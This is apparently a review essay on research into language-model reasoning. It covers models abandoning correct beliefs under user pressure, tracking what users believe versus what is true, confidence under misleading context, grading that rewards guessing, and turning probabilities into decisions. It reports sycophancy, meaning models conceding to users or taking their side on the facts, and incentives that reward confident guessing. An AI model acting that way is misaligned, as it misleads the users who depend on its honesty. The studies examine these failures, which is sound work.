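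A model can resist an argument without refuting it. If a clever argument seems to show that 2 + 2 = 5, a hidden flaw in the argument is far more likely than a mistake in elementary arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues expected models to keep deeply held beliefs even when they couldn't answer an opposing argument. Such beliefs can still be revisable, because the model could respond to evidence about the claim itself.

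The study shows that models can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way there in any run. A model with only a 1% chance of giving way at each turn would probably do so at least once in 100 turns, just as a careful author's book of 100 claims probably contains an error. The comparison is rough because earlier concessions stay in the conversation, so the turns aren't independent.

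Some of the models' answers may also have been role-play. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but role-play isn't always explicit. They also didn't test people with the same conversations, so the study can't show that models are more easily swayed than humans.

### What the user believes and what is true

A language model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain to please the user confuses the user's belief with the fact. "The user believes that Barcelona is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" can both be true, and a good assistant would keep track of both.

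*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) studied how well models track what a user believes. It used 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. In some conversations the user changed their mind after seeing new evidence, while in others there was pressure to change but no evidence. The models read the transcripts and estimated the user's views on a scale from −1 to +1.

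One of their measures shows why willingness to revise isn't enough for rationality:

evidence sensitivity = share of revisions when there is new evidence − share of revisions when there is none

An agent that always revises scores 0, as does one that never revises. An agent that revises in 90% of cases with evidence and 10% of cases without it scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. The study used this score to measure changes in a model's estimate of the user's views, but the same subtraction would work for an agent's own beliefs. When the models could look up earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B 0.19. These models are all from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

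Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting drift, which is change without evidence. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for following changes (0.83 to 0.74) and lower for resisting drift (0.61 to 0.81), but among the other five models, those that were better at one were also better at the other.

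A more serious problem is that the score for resisting drift is perfect whenever the user's views haven't changed, however far the model's estimate moved. The score is 1 minus the similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual views, and that similarity is 0 when the user's views stay the same. The transcripts were also written in advance, so the models couldn't influence the users, and the study can't show that models push users towards new opinions.

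It also has no questions about what is true, so a model could score well and still adopt every opinion it detected. BayesBench comes closer to testing whether models do this. Models read one person's account of a quarrel and judged whether that person was in the wrong. They were more inclined to take the person's side when they replied to the person as the account unfolded than when they only read it. At least in these open models, talking to a user affected their judgement of the facts. A better test would have a model report, in the same conversation, both what the user believes and what is true, and would vary whether the user is right.

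### Certainty and the reward for guessing

A common way to measure a model's certainty is to ask it the same question many times. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that one version of the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until several other agents in the conversation named Jacob Palis.

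This differs from the flat-Earth conversations because other people's answers can be evidence. Suppose an agent is 0.95 confident in Viana, and each source is eight times as likely to name Palis if Palis is right as if Viana is. One source naming Palis lowers the agent's confidence in Viana to 0.70, and a second, if independent, lowers it to 0.23. Switching to Palis could then be reasonable, even though that answer is wrong. But in other conditions, the context contained only true facts about the wrong person and never addressed the question. A model that changed its answer because of those facts would be making a faulty inference.

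Xu and colleagues found that a model's performance on related questions, for example about Viana's career, was a better predictor of which answers it would keep. They compared facts for which the model answered the related questions well with facts that seemed isolated. In a test with other agents' answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the well-connected facts and 23 on the isolated ones. It also declined to answer more often when a fact was isolated, which the standard models didn't do.

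Declining to answer is often the right response to uncertainty, but many tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, as Jhang notes. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. An agent with a credence of *c* in its best answer can expect to gain

*c* − *k*(1 − *c*)

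by giving it. When *k* = 0, this is positive for any credence above 0, so the agent should always guess. When *k* = 3, guessing pays only if the credence is above 0.75.

| Credence in the best answer | Expected gain if errors cost nothing | Expected gain if each error costs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The grading rule can also reverse the ranking of two models with the same knowledge. Suppose both are well calibrated, with a credence of 0.9 in each of their answers to 50 questions and 0.2 in each of their answers to another 50. A model that answers every question gets about 55 right and 45 wrong, while one that skips the second group gets about 45 right and 5 wrong. The first model ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, it scores about −80 and the second scores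 about 30. A developer who trains or selects models by accuracy will therefore tend to end up with the one that guesses.

This is a good argument about incentives, but changing the penalty isn't enough, because a model also has to be calibrated to decline at the right moments. A model that states 0.8 when it is right only 60% of the time will still answer under a penalty of 3, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average. Older research that Jhang reviews found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, a narrow range that makes it hard to distinguish what they know from what they only partly know.

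### From a good probability to a good decision

On everyday or factual questions, researchers usually don't know the right probability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by constructing the data themselves. They gave a model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked it to estimate the probability of that outcome in a new case. In a separate conversation, they asked it to label the new case, given the costs of a false alarm and a missed case.

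This let them divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Suppose the true probability that a patient is ill is 0.25, the loss from treating a healthy patient is 2, and the loss from failing to treat an ill one is 8. The expected loss is 0.75 × 2, or 1.5, with treatment and 0.25 × 8, or 2, without it. The model should therefore recommend treatment, and with these losses it should do so whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2.

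| Stated probability | Decision | Loss from the belief | Loss from the choice | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | No treatment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | Treatment | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes the right decision despite its stated belief, much like Rescher's operator with the two switches. It may have based its decision on a different probability from the one it stated. Sun and colleagues don't assume that a stated probability is the model's real belief.

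With zero or one feature, several recent models made no errors that affected their decisions, including GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. With five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to lose, mainly because their probabilities were inaccurate.

Some of those inaccuracies may have been good answers under a different, reasonable assumption. In the constructed data, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and this wasn't in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues instead scored the answers by how often the outcome had occurred in cases with exactly the same features, the losses from belief shrank.

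Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 did much worse, mainly because it had trouble making decisions based on probabilities. It lost heavily even with no features or one, where the probabilities are easy to estimate. When the researchers gave it the probability, its decision matched that probability only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose reliably when given the probability, so when its decisions didn't match the beliefs it stated in separate conversations, it had probably used different probabilities for the decision and the stated belief.

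Sun and colleagues found that training a language model either to state accurate probabilities or to make good decisions improved the other skill only a little. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on constructed data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's stated probabilities, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but barely changed its stated probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, and a second small model showed broadly the same pattern.

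Qwen3-8B also made better decisions, without additional training, when it had to state its probability first and then choose in the same conversation. Its probabilities were no more accurate than before, but it used them better when choosing.
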